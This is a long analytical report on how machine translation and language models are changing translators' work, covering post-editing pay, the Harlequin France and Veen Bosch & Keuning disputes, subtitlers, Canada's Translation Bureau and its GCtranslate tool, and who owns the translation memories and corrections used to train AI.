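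Nearly all of the translators regarded translation as a craft. Seven described reading the whole text before starting, to get a sense of its tone and difficult terms. One had to work out how to explain a Hot Pocket, an American microwave snack, to Chinese readers. A literary translator described being "the servant of two masters", because a faithful rendering of one author's bulky syntax would be unacceptable in English.

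When a job arrives with a machine draft, some of these decisions have already been made. Chechelnitsky and colleagues compare the remaining work to sewing a single seam instead of making a garment. They argue that calling this work "fixing" makes the machine's version look nearly finished, which helps to justify paying by the piece. This argument draws more on earlier research into online piecework than on the interviews, but it fits the agency's description of a chatbot's draft as ready for revision.

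The interviewees who could refuse work below their standards included a literary translator and a legal translator, both Traditionals over 65. They had long careers behind them and were protecting their reputations. The legal translator would not use language models because of confidentiality. She or he compared drafting with one to boiling something on the stove: "You can't turn your back to it."

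A medical translator in an in-house job had much less freedom. The translator was uncomfortable with language models for ethical reasons, including their environmental impact, but reported that the employer wanted staff to use AI to stay relevant and kept asking, "couldn't you go so much faster?" Salaried translators are protected from unpaid hours, but they can still face this kind of pressure.

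Two other Operationalists said their agencies allowed them to use only designated translation software. Such rules also take away the translator's choice, although they may have a good reason, such as keeping a client's text out of public chatbots. Both translators also described using language models, so the rules may have covered only some of their work.

It is hard to tell what gave people the power to refuse. All eight Operationalists were between 25 and 34 years old, and all four interviewees over 65 were Traditionals. Direct clients, a long-standing reputation and perhaps a pension tend to go together, and 19 interviews are too few to separate their effects.

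### What refusing costs

In the summer of 2022, when post-editing was still mostly optional, the SFT surveyed translators in France for 18 days. It emailed its roughly 1,600 members and posted an open link for non-members. Of those who responded, 57 percent did not accept post-editing work, and their objections went beyond low rates. Among them, 51 percent found the work uninteresting, so higher rates would persuade only some of them.

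The 57 percent figure overstates how many translators had refused post-editing work from a client, because 13 percent of those who gave reasons said nobody had offered them any. Without them, the share who refused is about half of the sample. Another 13 percent of those who gave reasons thought they lacked the skills.

The 43 percent who accepted post-editing spent about a fifth of their work on it, and fewer than one in three had any specific training. Acceptance was more common among translators in their twenties, who had the least experience, so beginners were already more likely to do post-editing before ChatGPT existed.

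A freelancer who refuses a client's tools risks losing the income from that client. Agencies supplied 43 percent of the average respondent's turnover, and almost half of the respondents relied on agencies for at least half of theirs. A freelancer who earns €3,000 a month, €1,290 of it from agencies, would lose €516 a month if the agencies moved all of this work to post-editing and cut the price per word by 40 percent, as in Belgium, while the number of words stayed the same.

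If the freelancer accepts and corrects as many words as before, their income from the agency falls to €774. If they refuse, they earn nothing from the agency and need €774 of translation elsewhere, at the old price, to earn as much as if they had accepted. That is 60 percent of the work they gave up, so it would take 60 percent of the old hours. Post-editing would take 69 percent if it saved as much time as in Merali's experiment.

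So refusing is the better choice for someone who can quickly replace three fifths of the lost work, but most freelancers probably can't. Asked by the SFT about their main way of finding clients, 45 percent named recommendations, which build up over years, and only 23 percent named approaching clients themselves. An established translator can wait for other clients, but a beginner with few recommendations has to keep the agency happy.

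More recent evidence suggests that some translators object to the lack of choice itself. Bowker and Rodrigues report that, in Girletti and Lefer's survey of freelancers in France, some found post-editing less attractive than translation, especially when clients imposed it and paid less for it.

### Harlequin France

Literary translators used to receive few post-editing offers. In late 2023, the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations (CEATL) asked members of its associations whether a client had ever wanted them to post-edit a literary text, and 152 of 1,497 (about 10%) said yes (CEATL, 2024). In CEATL's 2026 survey of 1,785 translators, about a third had received such offers (Facchini, 2026).

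Most translators who received an offer declined it. Nearly three quarters of those who accepted earned less than for ordinary translation. The two surveys reached different people, and translators worried about AI may have been more eager to answer the second. But the rise from a tenth to a third in under three years is too large to be explained only by differences in who replied.

The most prominent dispute in publishing concerns Harlequin, whose French division belongs to HarperCollins France and publishes short romance novels. In a joint statement on 15 December 2025, the French literary translators' association, ATLF (2025), and En chair et en os ("In flesh and bone"), a collective that campaigns for human translation, said that dozens of regular Harlequin translators had received phone calls telling them that their current contracts would be their last.

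According to the statement, Harlequin was giving up human translation series by series. A communications agency called Fluent Planet would put the novels through machine translation and recruit freelancers to post-edit the French. The translators could apply for that work without a guarantee of getting it, and many refused. Because French law treats them as independent authors, they had no right to notice or unemployment benefit, even after 20 years with the same publisher. The two groups called this an "invisible" mass redundancy.

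In Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026), HarperCollins France said it was "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet, and that Fluent Planet used experienced translators who relied on AI tools for part of their work. It added that no Harlequin series "has been translated solely using machine translation". The French trade magazine Livres Hebdo had already reported that HarperCollins France confirmed Fluent Planet would translate the Azur series from then on, as quoted in the Teach Me Tonight blog post *Harlequin France and AI Translation* (2025).

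Fluent Planet told The Bookseller that it combined its own language tools with "systematic human translation carried out by professional literary translators", according to Literary Hub's *Harlequin is firing its human translators*. It described the technology as a support tool. But it claims that its AI produces translations two to three times better than those of other language models, according to 404 Media's *HarperCollins Will Use AI to Translate Harlequin Romance Novels*, which suggests that its translators may not do most of the translating.

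The two sides therefore agree that Fluent Planet took over the work and uses AI. They disagree about whether its freelancers translate the text themselves or correct machine drafts. The publisher's denial does not settle this, because the translators never claimed that machines worked alone, only that people would correct the machine's drafts.

Before issuing the statement, ATLF had appealed for testimony from translators and concluded that at least two series, Azur and Black Rose, had stopped using their regular translators. Its annual report, ATLF (2026), says that these translators, some of whom had worked for Harlequin for decades, received offers to post-edit for Fluent Planet at a third of the translation rate. They would have to work three times as fast to earn the same per hour, but in the experiment on Margaret Atwood's novel, literary translators worked only about 1.8 times as fast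 with the best drafts. A fee this low makes sense only if the client expects light correction.

The testimony comes from people who had lost work, and ATLF used it in a campaign, but translators know first-hand what price they were offered. If the accounts are accurate, Harlequin's translators were told that the work would change but had little else that agreement requires. They could refuse only by losing their regular income, and the offer already set the price.

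More than 20 organisations backed ATLF's statement *Bradage de la traduction, plan social invisible* (2025) ("Translation sold off, an invisible redundancy plan"). They included the SFT, CEATL, a screenwriters' union, proofreaders, booksellers and a few small publishers.

In March 2023, ATLF and ATLAS, a body that promotes literary translation, jointly asked the book trade to be open immediately about its use of machine translation (ATLAS and ATLF, 2023). The Harlequin translators learned of the change by phone two and a half years later.

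### Veen Bosch & Keuning

In November 2024, The Bookseller's *Dutch publisher owned by Simon & Schuster to trial using AI* reported that Veen Bosch & Keuning (VBK), the largest publisher in the Netherlands, would use AI to translate some of its books into English. VBK's commercial director, Vanessa van Hofwegen, said the project covered fewer than ten titles, all commercial fiction. VBK had not sold the English rights to any of them and did not expect to, according to Publishers Weekly's *Dutch Publisher's AI Translation Plan Sparks Industry Concern*. There would be one round of editing, and VBK had asked the authors for permission.

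CEATL was "horrified", and its *Open Letter to Veen Bosch & Keuning* (2024) rejected VBK's claim that the process starts and ends with human action. The letter argued that machines don't translate but "merely generate textual material", and that post-editing a literary text takes much longer than translating it. Lalaurie's experience with a bad draft supports the claim about post-editing, but the experiments with professional literary translators found the opposite. Better evidence supports CEATL's other argument, that AI makes translations more alike.

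The writers' organisation PEN America condemned the plan too, objecting to the idea that commercial fiction needs a translator less than literary fiction does. The same question arises at Harlequin, where the books are also commercial and the translators had worked on them for years.

VBK's best defence is that nobody would have paid for human translations of these books, so no translator lost a commission. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis gave a similar reason when it announced AI translations into English in March 2025. It was choosing titles whose audience was too small to justify a human translation, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*. Harlequin can't use this defence, because it was already paying people to translate its books.

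The defence weakens if publishers apply it to more books. A publisher decides for itself which books have no market in English, and the more cheaply it can produce an acceptable translation, the more often it may conclude that a human translation isn't worth paying for. VBK's limit of ten titles prevented this during the trial but did not apply afterwards.

VBK asked authors, but not translators, for consent. Jonathan Karp, then chief executive of VBK's owner, Simon & Schuster, pointed out that many VBK authors control their own rights. The publisher therefore probably needed their permission. Translators have no rights in a book they have not yet translated, so they have no formal say in the decision. They can first agree or refuse when someone offers them the job of editing the AI translation.

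Jane Davis, who translates from Swedish, Norwegian and French, told The Bookseller about offers of post-editing work. Davis had accepted a few, for perhaps a quarter of the usual translation rate. The literary agent Barbara J. Zitwer told the magazine that the agency would not sell books to any publisher that used AI to translate them into English. An agent is in a stronger position to refuse than a freelance translator, because an agent can withhold a book the publisher wants, while a translator can withhold only their own labour, which the publisher is trying to use less of.

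### Subtitlers

Subtitlers face the same pressures, but they often work for an intermediary that serves a television channel or streaming service. The company that chose the tool may therefore not be the one offering the job. Petr Čermoch's pay cut, for example, came from an agency, not a channel.

The French association of subtitlers and dubbing translators, ATAA, protested in a press release titled *Machine-translated subtitling*. It later removed the name of the platform it had criticised but left the release online, because the job offers that subtitlers received had not changed. Freelancers depend on these offers, so the offers matter more to them than a company's public position.

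The association has also gone directly to the companies at the top of the chain. Its log for October 2022 lists preparatory meetings with groups of subtitlers and a first regular meeting with a representative of Netflix. Individual freelancers don't have this access, and their contact at an agency may have no power over the tool. ATAA also backed the Harlequin statement.

### Why employers impose the tools

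Cost is the reason publishers give most openly. HarperCollins France told Publishers Weekly that sales of its Harlequin series had been falling for several years, and that it wanted to keep publishing as many books as possible at the current price, €4.99 for Azur. The publisher pays the translator's fee once however many copies it sells, so the fee per copy rises as sales fall. With invented figures, a €4,000 translation adds 50 cents to the cost of each copy if the book sells 8,000, and €1 if it sells 4,000. Cutting the fee to a third would save 33 cents a copy at 8,000 sales and 67 cents at 4,000, minus whatever the agency charges.

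This is a real problem, and it explains why the publisher wants to spend less, but it is not evidence that the work has become three times easier. Translators who accept the lower fee are in effect subsidising the cover price. The SFT adds that companies' need to recoup large investments in AI encourages unrealistic expectations of how much a post-editor can do.

Employers also point to client demand. The medical translator's employer feared becoming irrelevant without AI, and many clients in Quebec insist on it, so an agency that refused could lose them to a competitor. But agencies help create this demand by advertising machine translation to clients, and a client who asks for AI may only want a lower price.

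Facchini reports a 2026 survey of 142 people in Czech publishing, few of them translators, in which nearly nine in ten said saving time was a relevant or decisive reason to use AI. They used it mostly for searches, brainstorming and promotional writing. Yet around 70 percent of those aged 30 to 39 felt pressured to use AI and were uncomfortable with that. The researchers stressed that their sample did not represent the industry, but it shows that people can find a tool useful and still feel they had no choice about using it.

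One reason to use a large language model (LLM) is consistency, as an in-house translator explained to Chechelnitsky and colleagues. The translator's company sent much of its work to agencies and did not know which freelancers did it. Some translations were very good and others very bad, and the company could not ask for the same good freelancer again. "So, at least with the LLM, it's consistent," the translator said.

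The problem here came from how the company bought translation. A named freelancer who works on every text for the same client would also be consistent, and would remember why the client prefers a particular term. Agencies have a commercial reason to keep freelancers anonymous, since a client who knew their names could hire them directly. A model that misunderstands a technical term can repeat the mistake in every manual.

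### Freelancers who don't tell the client

The same in-house translator noticed that the agencies had recently begun to deliver recognisably AI-generated text, although the company had ordered human translation. Here the client was the one who hadn't agreed, and either an agency or one of its freelancers may have used AI. Chechelnitsky and colleagues don't say how the translator recognised the text. Only careless work is easy to recognise, so this kind of evidence can't show how common the practice is.

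Freelancers have a clear financial reason not to tell clients they use AI. In the earlier pricing example, a translator whose speed rose from 400 to 600 words an hour earned $36 an hour for post-editing at half the usual price. If the same translator used the AI draft privately and charged the full price, they would earn $72 an hour. One translator Mao and Zheng interviewed earned less after a client asked whether they had used AI.

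A freelancer who uses a machine draft without telling the client doesn't necessarily harm the client. If the freelancer checks every sentence, the client gets the quality it paid for, and translators on a fixed price have always benefited from working faster. The practice becomes deceptive when the contract forbids machine translation, or when the freelancer puts a confidential text into a public chatbot or delivers a draft they have barely read. In the last case, the client pays for checking that nobody did and doesn't know to look for the errors machines make.

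The SFT also demands openness towards clients, arguing that everyone has a right to know whether an algorithm produced a text. But if a rule requires translators to disclose machine drafts and agencies can then cut the price, freelancers have a strong reason to break the rule.

Hiding the use of AI also hurts translators as a group. A company that pays human prices for unedited chatbot output will eventually ask why it needs the agency, and the in-house translator's colleagues already saw a language model as the answer to uneven quality. If the company drops the agency, careful freelancers there lose the work too, because the company never knew which of them had done it well.

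## Canada's Translation Bureau and its own AI tool

Translators at Canada's federal Translation Bureau are public employees with a union, so they can object to a tool together without giving up their jobs, whereas a freelancer can usually do little except turn down the work. Since 2025 they have faced a plan to shrink the Bureau by about a quarter, along with a new AI tool built from their own past translations.

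### What the Bureau does

The Bureau is part of Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), a government department, and translates and interprets for Parliament and other departments. On 31 March 2026 it had 1,172 employees, including 683 translators, 75 interpreters and 31 terminologists, according to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. Professionals translated about 253 million words that year, 43 million of them for Parliament.

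About 93 percent of the translation for departments goes from English into French, so bad translations mostly affect French speakers. Federal institutions are also legally required to publish in both official languages at the same time and at equal quality. *Demande d'information 5000077998*, a procurement document from the Meteorological Service of Canada, applies this rule to weather alerts. A forecaster may write part of a freezing rain warning in English at any hour of the night, and the service can't issue the warning until someone has translated that part into French.

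The Bureau depends on income from the departments it serves, which can take their work elsewhere. In 2025–26 the fund that covers this work took in C$141.6 million and spent C$146.3 million, about three quarters of it on pay. So when departments send less text, the Bureau soon has to consider how many people it employs.

### The plan to shed 339 posts

CFJC Today's *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau* (2025) reported that The Canadian Press had obtained highlights of the Bureau's 2025 to 2030 business plan in March 2025. The Bureau planned to lose 339 employees over five years by attrition, leaving posts empty when people retire or resign. It said it had to do this to stay financially viable because departments were turning to "free internet tools" or paying for their own AI tools, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts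 to translation bureau* (2026).

Internal documents support this explanation. For *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, Reevely and Hemmadi (2025) obtained a December 2024 Bureau presentation through an access-to-information request. It showed a 17 percent fall in departments' demand in 2023–24, although departments were producing more text. Justice Canada's own AI translator handled more than 57 million words in its first year, and the department acknowledged that the Bureau would otherwise have translated some of them.

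The government says it plans to make the reduction through attrition, though some coverage, such as Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*, could give the impression of layoffs. Mario Morneau, a PSPC spokesperson, told The Canadian Press that the reduction would include administrators and managers as well as translators, and that the final number would depend on demand.

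Attrition protects current staff from layoffs, but those who remain have more to do if the work doesn't shrink as fast as the staff. It also removes jobs that new graduates might have had.

The Bureau may be shrinking faster than planned. The union described the cut as nearly 25 percent, which implies that the Bureau started with at least 1,350 employees. The March 2026 count is about 180 lower, which is more than half of the planned reduction after one year of five. Reevely and Hemmadi gave a rounded figure of 1,300 employees in May 2025, and the fall from that figure is about 130. An even pace would have meant a loss of 68 in the first year, though the counts may not cover exactly the same people.

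### How the Bureau built GCtranslate

The Bureau responded to the free tools by creating its own. A speaker in a Canada School of Public Service video explained that public servants had been waiting days or even weeks for a translation, and some had begun pasting government text into free websites without knowing where it would be stored. The Bureau also worried that departments were wasting money by each building a separate system.

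The Bureau trained the new tool on its archive of bilingual texts, about 8 billion words, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025). The tool keeps its data in Canada, and public servants may use it for information up to Protected B, the security level for information whose release could seriously harm a person or an organisation.

PSPC launched the tool for its own staff in June 2025 and extended it to other bodies that autumn under the name GCtranslate. After a trial in seven departments and agencies, the wider roll-out began on 30 April 2026 and will continue until March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). By the end of June 2026, 69 federal organisations could use it.

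The table compares the Bureau's figures for its two services. The periods differ by a few months, and the language shares for professionals leave out Parliament and translators stationed with a single client.

| | Professionals | GCtranslate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2025 to March 2026 | June 2025 to June 2026 |
| Words translated | 253 million | 380 million |
| English into French | 93% | 70% |
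| French into English | 7% | 30% |

Many of the 380 million words put through GCtranslate would probably never have reached translators. The tool translates more text from French into English than the reverse, which suggests that many people use it to read a French-speaking colleague's email or to write to an English-speaking one. But nobody outside the government can tell how much of the total replaced paid translation.

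### Who checks the output

In May 2026, the Treasury Board, which sets rules for the public service, made GCtranslate the default AI tool for routine internal translation. Under the Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, a professional translator must review "high-impact" translations, such as those meant for the public or a minister. For other translations, review is only "strongly recommended", and the notice does not specify who should do it. Institutions must confirm within 90 days that they have adopted the tool, but they don't have to report how many translations professionals reviewed.

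In an internal presentation, the Translation Bureau tells staff that AI translation is appropriate for informal emails, personal notes and the minutes of internal meetings, but that errors could have serious consequences in laws, Cabinet papers, contracts and safety advisories. It also warns that a machine can translate the English word "bin" as *poubelle*, a garbage can. The Bureau had earlier collected a picture of a sign with this mistake. The sign, which predates GCtranslate, was apparently at a security checkpoint and told French speakers to throw their keys and phones in the garbage.

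Under these rules, public servants have to judge how much harm an error might do. An English-speaking manager who uses the tool to translate a memo about sick leave into French may see the memo as routine and be unable to tell whether the French is right.

The 2026 federal budget goes further than the rules. It states that a human reviews every GCtranslate text before use, according to *Traduction : défendre l'expertise humaine face aux progrès technologiques* (Semah, 2026), an article in the Manitoba newspaper La Liberté. The budget put the total length of these texts at more than 400 million words. If the Bureau's 683 translators had checked all of them at 600 words an hour, the speed in the earlier pricing example, each would have spent nearly 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The claim can be true only if the reviewer is usually the public servant who asked for the translation.

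In December 2026 the union complained that more and more government translation goes through AI without any review, Vachon (2026) reported in *Fédéral* for the French-language news service ONFR.

### The errors reported in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the technology site MobileSyrup reported in *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* that GCtranslate had made many errors in its first six months. Semah also mentions the tool's recent failings and links to a report by the public broadcaster Radio-Canada.

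The errors date from the second half of 2025, when only a few organisations had the tool, and the government says it has improved the translations since. The number of errors also means little without the number of words translated. GCtranslate handled more than 60 million words in its first three months, so one error per 10,000 words would have produced more than 6,000 errors. A useful measure would be the number and severity of errors remaining in a random sample of texts that public servants sent or published. In its June 2026 release, the government says that translators assess the tool's quality, but it gives no scores.

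### The union, the department and the Commissioner

The Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE) represents about 800 federal translators, interpreters and terminologists. It has opposed the plan since the day the press reported it. CAPE argued in *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025) that translators would have to work faster with fewer resources, and that French speakers would get worse information than English speakers.

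Nearly 70 academics joined the campaign in April 2025, during a federal election. A letter from university translation teachers, CAPE's *Nos droits linguistiques menacés par des machines?* (2025) ("Our language rights threatened by machines?"), warned that AI relies mostly on English data and can write French that sounds like English. The concern about English data is weaker for GCtranslate, which was trained on the Bureau's own bilingual texts. Its French may still sound like English, though, because most of the French in those texts was probably translated from English.

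CAPE demanded that the government cancel the cuts, fund the Bureau permanently and make its services free and mandatory for departments again. It also wanted the minister responsible for culture to oversee the Bureau. Free and mandatory services would remove the main reason for the plan, since departments would no longer save money by using another tool. But taxpayers would then pay for professional translation of texts that departments now consider too minor for it.

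Antoine Hersberger, the CAPE vice-president for translators, told Reevely and Hemmadi that the government should pay for translators to experiment with AI while keeping up quality. But he said management was using AI tools to push translators to handle more words at lower quality, and that public servants could also ask translators to check GCtranslate's output. In December 2026 he told Vachon that clients often expected hundreds of thousands of words in a few days. These are a union official's accounts, and the Bureau has published no figures on output per translator that could test them.

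The department says GCtranslate complements its translators by handling routine text and leaving them the complex work. Morneau added that the Bureau would adjust its plans if demand for translation rose. But the government now influences that demand by telling institutions to use GCtranslate by default, so some of the text that might have kept translator posts open will go to the tool instead.

Kelly Burke, the Commissioner of Official Languages, takes a position between the two. Burke told The Canadian Press that translation must meet "the highest standards of quality" and that AI can be useful if a qualified professional is involved. That condition is stricter than the Treasury Board's rule, which lets routine texts go out without a professional's involvement. According to the Commissioner's annual report, institutions must respect their language obligations when they cut budgets. In the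 statement quoted by The Canadian Press, Burke promised to monitor the situation but did not ask the government to drop the plan.

In October 2026 CAPE renewed its campaign and accused the government of hypocrisy, because Prime Minister Mark Carney had cited protections for French when he suspended trade talks with the United States. On 20 October, on the eve of collective bargaining, CAPE held a rare joint press conference on Parliament Hill with two other public service unions, PSAC and PIPSC. Two Bloc Québécois MPs and the New Democratic Party's labour spokesperson joined them, according to Rebei (2026) in *« Le français en paye le prix »* ("French is paying the price").

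### Whether anyone consulted the translators

Translators evaluated GCtranslate's output during the trial, and the government says it will periodically retrain the model on data that professionals have selected. Their judgements may well have improved the tool. But the Bureau was asking them to test a product, which is a normal part of an employee's job and gives them no say in how the government uses it.

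Neither the June 2026 release nor the Treasury Board's notice mentions consulting translators or CAPE about whether to make GCtranslate the default, which texts need a professional, or how many posts to cut. CAPE evidently had not agreed to the cuts, since it demanded that the minister reverse them.

The campaign has had no visible effect on those decisions. The planned reduction was still 339 in October 2026, the same as in March 2025, while the tool spread from one department to dozens of organisations. CAPE might claim some credit for the rule on high-impact texts, but the Translation Bureau was already giving similar advice during the trial. Its *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* told people to ask for a professional if an error could endanger someone or violate their language rights.

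### What union membership changed

The Bureau's translators are much better protected than the Harlequin translators, who learned by phone that their contracts were ending. The Bureau's translators still have salaries, and their union can raise the issue with Parliament without any one translator risking their next job.

CAPE membership has not protected the Bureau's translators from pressure to work faster. Hersberger's account closely resembles that of the in-house medical translator whose employer kept asking for more speed. The union may also have done nothing for freelancers, whom it does not represent. Hersberger said that the Bureau was outsourcing less, which increased his members' workload. If so, some of the drop in demand affected people outside the union first.

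It is unclear how much of the employees' protection comes from CAPE. The government may have chosen attrition because it is cheaper or less controversial than dismissals, and nobody has compared the Bureau with a similar employer that has no union. CAPE can also appeal to the law on equal quality in French, which a union of subtitlers or game translators could not do.

The new round of bargaining will be a better test of translators' influence over AI. The last round produced a tentative agreement in May 2023 (Government of Canada, *Government reaches a tentative agreement for the Translation (TR) group*, 2023), two years before the tool's launch. Nineteen months of public protest have not given translators a say over AI, but a new agreement would if it limited daily output or guaranteed time to check machine drafts.

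## Who owns translators' texts and corrections

Canada's Translation Bureau could build GCtranslate because it already had a huge archive of bilingual text. Agencies hold similar archives, written mostly by freelancers. Many translators suspect that this material trains the systems that now compete with them. Whether they can object depends on who owns the text.

### From a keystroke to a training set

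Suppose the machine translates "Do not open the valve while the pump is running" as *Ouvrez la vanne pendant que la pompe fonctionne*, which leaves out the negative. The freelancer adds *N'* and *pas* in fewer than ten keystrokes and confirms the segment. The software saves the English sentence and the corrected French as a pair in the translation memory. If the agency's platform also keeps the draft, the agency has the English sentence, a wrong translation and the corrected one.

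Standard file formats can record who translated each segment. But Moorkens, Lewis and colleagues reported in *Translation Resources and Translator Disempowerment* (2016) that agencies typically remove this information before they reuse a translation memory or return it to the client. After that, nobody can tell which freelancer made a correction.

The agency can then merge its translation memories, delete duplicates and faulty pairs, and train a model on the rest. The English and the corrected French help a translation system learn to produce that French. If the agency also has the faulty draft, it can train an automatic post-editor to make the same correction, or a quality estimation program to score the draft below the corrected version. Training splits each sentence into words and parts of words, and makes very small changes to the model's internal numbers so that it favors the corrected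 version.

### Four routes into the machine

In *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, Yamada (2026) argues that translators have taught machines for decades without recognition or pay. Yamada divides the supply of data into four stages, because a remedy for one would not fix the others.

Translators first pass their rights to an agency. Yamada writes that most agency contracts assign the translation memory to the agency or its client, but gives no count of contracts. Moorkens and colleagues also found that handing over the memory had become normal, even where the contract did not mention ownership. Freelancers who refused risked their standing with the agency and possibly their payment.

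Many translators had accepted this because they gained from it too. A translation memory mostly helps people who work for the same client or in the same field, so each translator benefited from colleagues' earlier work. A machine translation system trained on the same memory can serve different clients, sometimes with no translator involved.

Next, the agency trains its own system on the memories or sells them. Yamada says some large agencies train their own systems this way but names none. The Canadian Bureau is a documented case, although it is a public employer. The trade in memories is old. Smith (2009) described files that companies could buy, sell and license. It is unknown how many agencies train on memories or sell them today, or whose translations they use.

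Developers also collect translations from the open web. This stage is better documented because the resulting collections, such as OPUS and ParaCrawl, are public. They contain government documents, subtitles and volunteers' translations. A freelancer's translation of a confidential manual would end up there only if the client published it in both languages.

The last stage is post-editing, which Yamada regards as continuous teaching because every correction pairs a machine's error with its repair. But corrections teach the machine only if the agency stores and trains on them, which a freelancer usually cannot check. "Unpaid" is also only partly accurate, since the agency pays the freelancer to correct the manual, but not for reusing the corrections as training data. By contrast, linguists whom AI developers hire to correct translations are paid to produce training data.

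Yamada's broader claim, that translators are losing work to AI trained on their own labour, fits dedicated translation systems better than language models. Those systems learn from pairs of sentences, and people translated most of the pairs. Language models learn mainly from text in one language at a time, as Yamada accepts. Yamada also points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from research on machine translation. This shows that translation mattered in the history of AI, but not that current models rely on translators' sentences to translate.

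In *Translation and data ethics*, Moorkens and Jannet (2026) cite research by Balashov suggesting that language models' ability to translate comes from links they form between languages during training, rather than from texts paired with their translations. But Yamada cites a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that fairly small amounts of paired text can improve a multilingual model if the developers filter out bad translations. Translators' work therefore probably improves language models without being the main source of their ability to translate.

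### What one correction is worth

Suppose an agency has an archive of 8 billion words, as large as the Canadian one, and earns an extra €10 million from a system trained on it. Dividing that money equally would give about an eighth of a cent per word. The translator of the ten-word valve sentence would receive just over one cent, and someone who had contributed a million words would receive €1,250, compared with the €100,000 they earned for translating them at €0.10 a word.

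The sentence saves far more money as a match in the translation memory. If the agency pays 30 percent of the full rate for exact matches, it or its client saves 70 cents each time the sentence recurs.

Even one cent may be too much for a typical sentence, because the system would work just as well without it. Some corrections are worth more than the average. Correcting the missing negative shows developers where the system fails, whereas a sentence that the system already translates well does little to improve it. A few thousand careful corrections in one subject could be valuable, though no single correction would be. Paying the right people would also be hard, because tracing one translator's contribution to a large model is "incredibly difficult or practically impossible", according to an earlier chapter by Moorkens and Lewis that Moorkens and Jannet quote.

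Yamada thinks human translations are becoming more valuable. A 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues found that models degrade when developers train one generation after another on AI-generated text, which is increasingly common on the web. This argument applies less to post-edited translations than to those made from scratch, because a post-edited text begins as machine output and, as Toral found, keeps some of its sameness. Agencies are buying fewer translations made from scratch, which, if Yamada is right, are becoming scarce.

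### When copyright protects a translation

Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a translation has its own copyright. Anyone who wants to publish a French translation of a recent English novel needs permission from both the author and the translator. A new translation of a nineteenth-century novel belongs to its translator even though the original is free to use. Moorkens and Jannet add that the original author may not base a further translation on the translator's version without asking.

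Copyright protects a translation only if it is original, but the convention does not define originality. In some EU countries it depends on how far the text is the translator's own intellectual creation, while American courts require a minimum degree of creativity. A translated novel easily passes either test, but many segments of a translated manual may not. TAUS's *language data ownership and copyright in translation*, an article from an industry body that deals in language data, concludes that copyright does not cover short, commonplace phrases. *Appuyez sur le bouton vert* ("Press the green button") is probably such a phrase.

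A translation memory may be protected as a database even if many of its sentences have no protection individually. EU law gives 15 years of protection to whoever made a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. An agency that merged and cleaned thousands of files could argue that it made such an investment. When Moorkens and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no court ruling on who owns translation data.

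Copyright also leaves out much of what clients value in a translator. It protects the sentences but not the style, preferred terms or habit of spotting ambiguities. Yamada observes that a model can learn these patterns without copying any sentence.

### When a post-edited text has no author

Machine output that nobody has edited generally has no copyright of its own, because no person made the creative choices. In the United States, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), a text is protected only if a person determined enough of its expression. Creative changes to AI output can meet this requirement, but writing a prompt is not enough.

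Post-editors therefore own their changes only if those changes are creative. Restoring a missing negative is vital to the machine's operator but involves no creative choice. The literary translators who heavily rewrote GPT-4's version of Margaret Atwood's text would have a much stronger claim. *Literary Post-editing and the Question of Copyright* (Taivalkoski-Shilov and Koponen, 2024) reaches the same general conclusion, that protection depends on how much the post-editor intervened and how original the result is. It examines two published books that began as machine translations, whose two post-editors felt differently about how far the text was their own.

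Better drafts and instructions to do only light post-editing both weaken the post-editor's claim, because they leave less to change. A translator who moves from translation to post-editing may therefore lose a right as well as part of the fee. Publishers may also be unable to stop a rival from copying the machine-written parts of a new translation of an old novel. With a recent novel, the original author's copyright would still prevent this.

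### What agencies' terms provide

Translators who hold copyright in their work often sign it away. Acolad's *General Terms and Conditions for Vendors* (2026) make the agency "exclusive owner, as and when they are produced, of all Deliverables". Deliverables are all items the freelancer produces under the agreement, in any form, a definition broad enough to include translation memories and corrections. The freelancer is paid only the price of the job and waives moral rights, such as the right to be named, as far as the law allows. The ownership clause does not mention training AI, but it lets Acolad exploit, adapt and license the work for any purpose.

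Acolad also forbids freelancers to use machine translation unless it asks them to, and then they may use only the output it supplies. Its stated reasons are "confidentiality, traceability and quality". These reasons justify keeping a client's unpublished manual out of a public chatbot, but they do not explain why Acolad needs to own everything. It probably does so because clients want to publish and change their manuals without asking a freelancer. The agency could give clients that freedom without also acquiring the right to train a system on the translation, and a model contract could separate the two rights.

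The British agency Translayte is introducing a platform, Cipher, which drafts translations for freelancers to correct. Translayte's *Partner Terms of Engagement* (2026) require freelancers to report persistent problems with the drafts "to enable the Company to improve the system". The clause offers no separate payment for these reports. This is close to the unpaid teaching Yamada describes, though reporting faults is a smaller commitment than agreeing that every correction may become training data.

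Translayte's freelancers may not use any company or client material to train outside AI tools. The company treats a breach of this rule as a breach of confidentiality and data protection, which makes sense for an agency that handles people's certificates and other personal documents. But its definition of confidential information also covers translation memories and anything else freelancers create while doing the work. Freelancers may not use their own corrections to improve a private tool, although Translayte may learn from them.

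Software companies' terms vary. The *Terms of Service* of Phrase, a widely used translation platform, define whatever a customer or its users upload, create or translate there as "Customer Content". If an agency holds the account, the agency is the customer, even if a freelancer did the translation. TM-Town, a site whose customers are translators storing their translation memories, promises in its *Terms of Service* that it will not sell the memories and that they are "NOT used to train machine translation".

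### Training without permission

Copyright holders cannot always stop others from training on their work. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". Companies with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the rights holder has opted out. For work on the web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data.

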